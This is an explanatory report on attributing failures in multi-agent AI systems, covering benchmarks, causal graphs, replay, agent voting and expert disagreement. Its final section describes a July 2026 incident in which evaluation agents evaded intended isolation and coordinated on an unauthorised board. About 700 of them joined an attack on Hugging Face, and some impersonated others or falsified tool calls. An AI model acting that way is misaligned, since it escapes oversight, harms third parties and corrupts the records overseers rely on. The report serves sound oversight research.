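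If an orchestrator has to keep its own log, a team can at least score that log against the actual execution log, as *Design and Implementation of Agentic Orchestrations and Orchestration of Agents* (2026) does. This requires an independent log, though, and a harness that has one could use it directly to list which agent and model produced each output.

An automatic list also needs accurate wording. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if an agent had read even one line that appeared in no other file. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8 percent read less than half of the lines. If a harness listed the files in those runs as "reviewed", the list itself would be false, whereas "opened" would be accurate.

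The orchestrator's prose could still contradict the list. A simple precaution is to tell the orchestrator not to name any agents and have a program search its text for their names. The search would miss "I calculated the growth rate", so a checker should also look for first-person claims.

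## Working out which agent caused a failure

If the chart in the invented run shows a figure for the wrong year, even a complete log isn't enough to determine whether the coder is to blame, because it doesn't show what would have happened if the coder had acted differently. The local test in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* can find where an unsupported sentence entered a report, but a failed task may contain many errors, most of which didn't cause the failure.

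### The decisive error

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. The usual definition comes from Shaokun Zhang and colleagues (2025), who introduced a benchmark called Who&When. They look for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success:

```
D = all pairs (i, t) where F(run) = 1 and F(run with step t corrected) = 0
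decisive error = the pair in D with the smallest t
```

Here i is an agent, t is the step at which it acted, and F is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Correcting a step means replacing the action with the right one and letting everything after it happen again. For the chart with the wrong year, the steps might be:

| Step | Agent | Action | Would a correction fix the chart? |
|---|---|---|---|
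| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks for last year's figure | Nothing to correct |
| 2 | First researcher | Finds the right page | Nothing to correct |
| 3 | First researcher | Copies the figure for the year before | Yes |
| 4 | Coder | Puts that figure into the script | Yes |
| 5 | Coder | Runs the script | No |

The coder passed on the first researcher's mistake. It could still have kept the error out of the chart by checking the year, so step 4 is in D as well. The researcher is responsible under the definition only because step 3 came earlier.

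The result depends on what counts as a correction. Someone who thinks the orchestrator should have told the researcher to double-check the year would find an error in step 1 and blame the orchestrator instead.

The definition also gives no answer when two separate errors each spoil the result. If the coder had also mislabelled the axis, correcting only the year or only the label would leave a bad chart, so D would be empty. The Causal Agent Replay method uses Shapley values to divide credit among interacting steps. A step's Shapley value is the average difference it makes across the possible combinations of the other steps. According to *ReplayRCA* (2026), the validation of Causal Agent Replay used only synthetic models.

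Sometimes no agent is at fault, because the task is impossible or its automatic test rejects correct answers. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) started with 100 failed runs and excluded 12 that the agents' behaviour had not caused. People seem to find it fairly easy to tell defective tasks from agents' faults. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, annotators who did this on a software benchmark had a kappa of 0.929. The best automated judge, which could run code and tests, reached 0.833. Weaker judges too often attributed an agent's failure to the task.

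### Reading the log

Who&When contains 184 logs of failed runs, and experts labelled each with one responsible agent and one decisive step. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), 126 of the logs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents automatically, and 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand. The Magentic-One logs average 51.6 turns, with the decisive error at about turn 16.

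The first methods asked a language model to find the error. The model could read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found the error, or repeatedly split the log in two and keep the half it judged to contain the error. Nian and colleagues used the same three searches to test names recovered from watermarks. A model that reads the whole log can use later events as clues, but it may lose track of details if the log is long. A model that stops partway can't tell whether a later step repaired the error.

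The best of these methods named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases, and the best at finding the step, a different method, was right in 14.2 percent. Later scores are much higher. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, present a system called CHIEF that beat eight earlier methods on the same benchmark:

| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
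| Best first methods, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CHIEF, 2026 | Automatically assembled teams | 76.80% | 52.00% |
| CHIEF, 2026 | Hand-designed teams | 77.59% | 29.31% |

These are among the best published results, though a newer method may have done better. On the hand-designed teams, CHIEF found the labelled step in 17 of 58 logs. A developer could use CHIEF to decide which agent to examine first, but would still have to look for the error.

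More complete records make failures easier to attribute. *ReplayRCA* notes that another benchmark, TraceElephant, improved attribution by providing full execution traces and an environment for repeating the run. A team that keeps only the agents' messages therefore makes later diagnosis harder, even if every message is labeled with the right agent.

### Building a causal graph from the log

CHIEF divides the log into subtasks. Within each subtask, a language model sorts each agent's work into observations, thoughts, actions and results. CHIEF then links the subtasks, the agents and the individual steps, and records which steps used the output of other steps.

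For each subtask, a model also writes a "virtual oracle", a description of the goal, the necessary inputs, the evidence to check and the criteria for success. CHIEF works backwards through the subtasks and compares each result with its oracle. If a result doesn't match, CHIEF examines the agents and then their steps.

This produces a list of suspects, which CHIEF narrows down with a series of rules:

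- If a step received good inputs and produced a bad output, the error started there.
- If the agents went round in circles, the planner is responsible if it kept giving the same instruction despite repeated errors. The agent carrying out the plan is responsible if the planner tried new approaches and the results were still wrong.
- If bad data passed from step to step, the error started where good data first became bad.
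- If a later step repaired the damage, the earlier error doesn't count.

For the wrong chart, CHIEF should detect that the coder's input already had the wrong year and trace the error back to the first researcher. A provenance graph from the harness could make this more reliable, since CHIEF otherwise has to infer the links from the log.

In CHIEF's last stage, called counterfactual attribution, a model judges from the log whether a different action would have helped, without rerunning anything. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what happened alongside it. Such judgments can still be useful, because CHIEF clearly matches the experts' labels more often than simpler methods do. But the experts also worked from logs, so a high score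 shows agreement with their opinion of the cause.

### Replaying a run with one step changed

The direct way to test whether a step caused a failure is to change it and let the agents continue from there. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates this to produce labelled examples. For each step of a failed run, starting with the first, a model that has the correct answer proposes a small correction without giving away the whole solution, and the agents continue from the corrected step. The first step whose correction leads to success is labelled the decisive error.

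This procedure can identify the wrong step by chance because agents don't behave the same way every time. Suppose a team would succeed in 40 percent of reruns without any correction. The chance that at least one of the first three reruns succeeds is then 1 − 0.6³, or 78 percent, so the blame will often fall on an early step that did no harm. The published algorithm tries each correction once. A safer test would do several reruns for each step with the correction and several without it, then compare the success rates. That multiplies the amount of computation, which is already high for long runs.

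AgenTracer also creates failures from successful runs. It corrupts one step and keeps the result if the run now fails, so the position of the error is known from the start. *Who&When Pro* uses this approach on a larger scale, with 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks. It replays the successful run exactly up to the chosen step before inserting the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that it does this because the part before the error may also change if the agents generate the whole run again. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* covers 15 agent frameworks and 18 types of error, and keeps only errors that turn success into failure.

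These labels have a much firmer basis than a judgment made from reading a log, but inserted errors may not resemble the errors agents make on their own.

Exact replay is harder than it sounds. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the state of a test environment at 24 points, restored each state and compared what followed with the original run. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could introduce variation. The environment made tools fail at random, either 5 or 20 percent of the time.

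| Comparison | 5% tool failures | 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Restored copies differed from one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Restored copies differed from the original run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| The same, after also restoring the random number generator's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

The saved states had matching hashes and the copies agreed with one another, so an engineer who compared only the copies would have concluded that the replay was exact. But the states didn't include the random number generator's position, so different tools failed after the restore than in the original run. None of these differences changed the final grade, and the experiment doesn't show how much they would affect a real agent, but it does show that a replay system needs testing against the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any earlier replay method.

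Even a perfect replay can identify a fix that works rather than the agent that caused the failure. *ReplayRCA* gives credit to a diagnosis if acting on it rescues the run, and acknowledges that the successful fix may not address the earliest cause. Telling the coder to check every date would have rescued the chart, although the researcher made the mistake. That diagnosis may be better for a developer who wants the next run to work, but it is wrong for a customer who wants to know which supplier's agent was at fault.

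### Training a model to find the error

Replaying every failure takes a lot of computation, so AgenTracer uses its labelled runs to train a small model, AgenTracer-8B, to identify the agent and step that caused a failure from the log alone. The training used more than 2,000 runs and rewarded the model for identifying the right agent and the right step. On Who&When, AgenTracer-8B beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18 percent. Its feedback also improved the performance of two existing multi-agent systems by 4.8 to 14.2 percent, which is good evidence that its diagnoses are useful in practice.

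However, a trained model may learn patterns specific to a benchmark instead of how to find causes. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained judges on a benchmark called ALFAgent, where the point at which the agent's written reasoning stops gives away the answer. Even a small judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored at least 99.7 percent, 41 points above GPT-4.1. The trained judges had learned to look for this stopping point, and their scores fell by between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after it.

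*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes DuoTrace, which trains a model on successful runs and then measures how unusual each step of a failed run is. A language model examines only the most unusual steps and the steps around them. This method needs no labelled errors and gives the language model much less to read. But an unusual step may be harmless, and a common mistake, such as copying the number from the wrong column, may look normal.

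### Asking the agents

Each agent in a run has part of the evidence about a failure, so the agents could help find the cause. *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this. First, a model that took no part in the run lists everything that could have failed, including agents, software, equipment and people. Each agent then reviews its own work and what it saw of the others. In the full version, the agents read one another's reviews and ask questions. Finally, each agent votes in private, and a program combines the votes.

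The researchers compared this with a single model that reads the whole log. They used three models on 121 Who&When cases and two new sets of cases, one about robot-assisted rehabilitation and one about financial trading with up to 12 agents. That made nine comparisons:

| Version | Comparisons in which the agents beat the single judge |
|---|---|
| Full procedure, with sharing and questions | 8 of 9 |
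| Private reviews and votes only | 9 of 9 |

The simpler version led by up to 50 percentage points, and its lead was statistically significant in eight comparisons. Sharing made the results worse because the agents tended to settle on the same culprit, often the wrong one. Letting them question one another broke up the false agreement but didn't restore accuracy, and it cost far more.

This suggests that in an orchestrated system, the harness should collect each agent's review before the orchestrator summarises any of them. The reviews are still declared records, and an agent may defend its own work or invent an explanation. A vote reduces the effect of one bad account, but it helps less if all the agents run on the same model and tend to make the same mistakes.

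### Whether a failure has a single cause

Nearly all of these methods attribute a failure to one agent and one step. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct attribution. They hired three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, to examine 289 logs independently. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked and had to explain what the agent should have done instead. The work took about 346 hours in all.

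All three experts marked only 16.2 percent of the steps that at least one of them marked. Two experts marked another 27.8 percent, and a single expert marked the remaining 56.1 percent. In and colleagues attribute this to different ideas about how to do the task. If one expert expects an agent to search the web first and another accepts it starting with code, they will disagree about whether writing code first was an error.

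The CHIEF paper gives a similar example, in which a user wanted something within a five-minute walk and the system ignored the limit. The failure appeared at step 19, but the cause could be how the orchestrator handled the limit at step 14 or the web-browsing agent overlooking it at step 16.

In and colleagues therefore rank the steps by how many experts marked them. They ask a model for its diagnosis three times, rank its answers the same way, and score how closely the two rankings agree, with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on logs from hand-designed teams, where random guessing scored 0.13, and 0.79 on logs from automatically assembled teams, where guessing scored 0.31. Combining models from different companies raised the best scores to 0.50 and 0.82. The researchers conclude that models are better at identifying the cause of a failure than results on Who&When suggested,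 and that Who&When counted reasonable answers as wrong.

That is only partly convincing. The new score gives credit for finding any of several steps, so it would be higher even if the models were no better at finding the decisive one. Some steps that only one expert marked may also have been marked by mistake. And the experts marked every step they considered harmful, so their disagreement doesn't show how often they would have chosen different decisive errors. Still, if three experts agree on so few steps, a tool that reports one answer with no alternatives makes that answer look more certain than it is. A ranked list with reasons would better reflect the uncertainty, and replay could then test the first few entries.

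### Tracing 1,200 agents after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had intended to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, illustrates attribution at this scale. Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on August 26.

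They worked mainly from two records. One was a copy of the board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had signed with names they chose. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied, each with the actions and written reasoning of one agent's run. The model's name would have been little help in telling the agents apart, because about 95 percent of them ran on the same internal research model.

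Agents declared their own names on the board, and nothing stopped one agent from using another's. One agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another after confusing their names. Near the end of the period, at least 19 agents published keys and began to sign messages. Readers could use the signatures to check whether two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not to work out which agent had first claimed a name.

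The investigators were at first unsure whether each name referred to one agent, so they had an AI system search the transcripts for the origin of 100 randomly chosen messages. For 93 messages, it found the exact action that produced the message. For six more, it found the agent but not the action, and for one it found neither. After that, METR was more confident that a name usually belonged to a single agent.

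This worked only because the collection of transcripts was nearly complete. With an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, the investigators had identified the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack. Even in the larger set, most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because resets had erased it. Two of the 100 messages were sent during such a gap, and the agent that sent them later wrote in its reasoning that it did not remember doing so.

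The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

Agents had falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler cases. Although a transcript is an instrumented record, its reliability depends on agents having no access to the system that writes it.

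METR could trace influence from one agent to another quite well. One agent issued about 10 percent of assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that led back to it. The transcripts could also help distinguish copying from coincidence. Two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and METR believes the second had the idea independently. In its reasoning, the second agent treated the mailbox as a new convention it might introduce. A later agent inspected an existing mailbox and deliberately copied it.

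None of this shows what would have happened without the coordinating agent. Other agents might have taken over its role, as several did later. METR says it is difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The investigators could not test this by replaying an agent with the coordinator's messages removed, because OpenAI had deactivated the main model after the incident and the investigators had no access to it. They also did not learn why a large group of agents stopped at the same moment on July 12.

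METR relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out their motives. It could compare this reasoning with their actions, which is an advantage over an interview afterwards. But an agent's account of cause and effect could be wrong even when the agent had no apparent reason to mislead. The agent that posted the board's first message later concluded that many others had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently not realising that its own message had inspired them.

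The investigators also relied on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR checked what it could by hand and noticed no deliberate deception, but says it might have missed some. Much of METR's account of who influenced whom therefore rests on what AI agents inferred from other agents' records.
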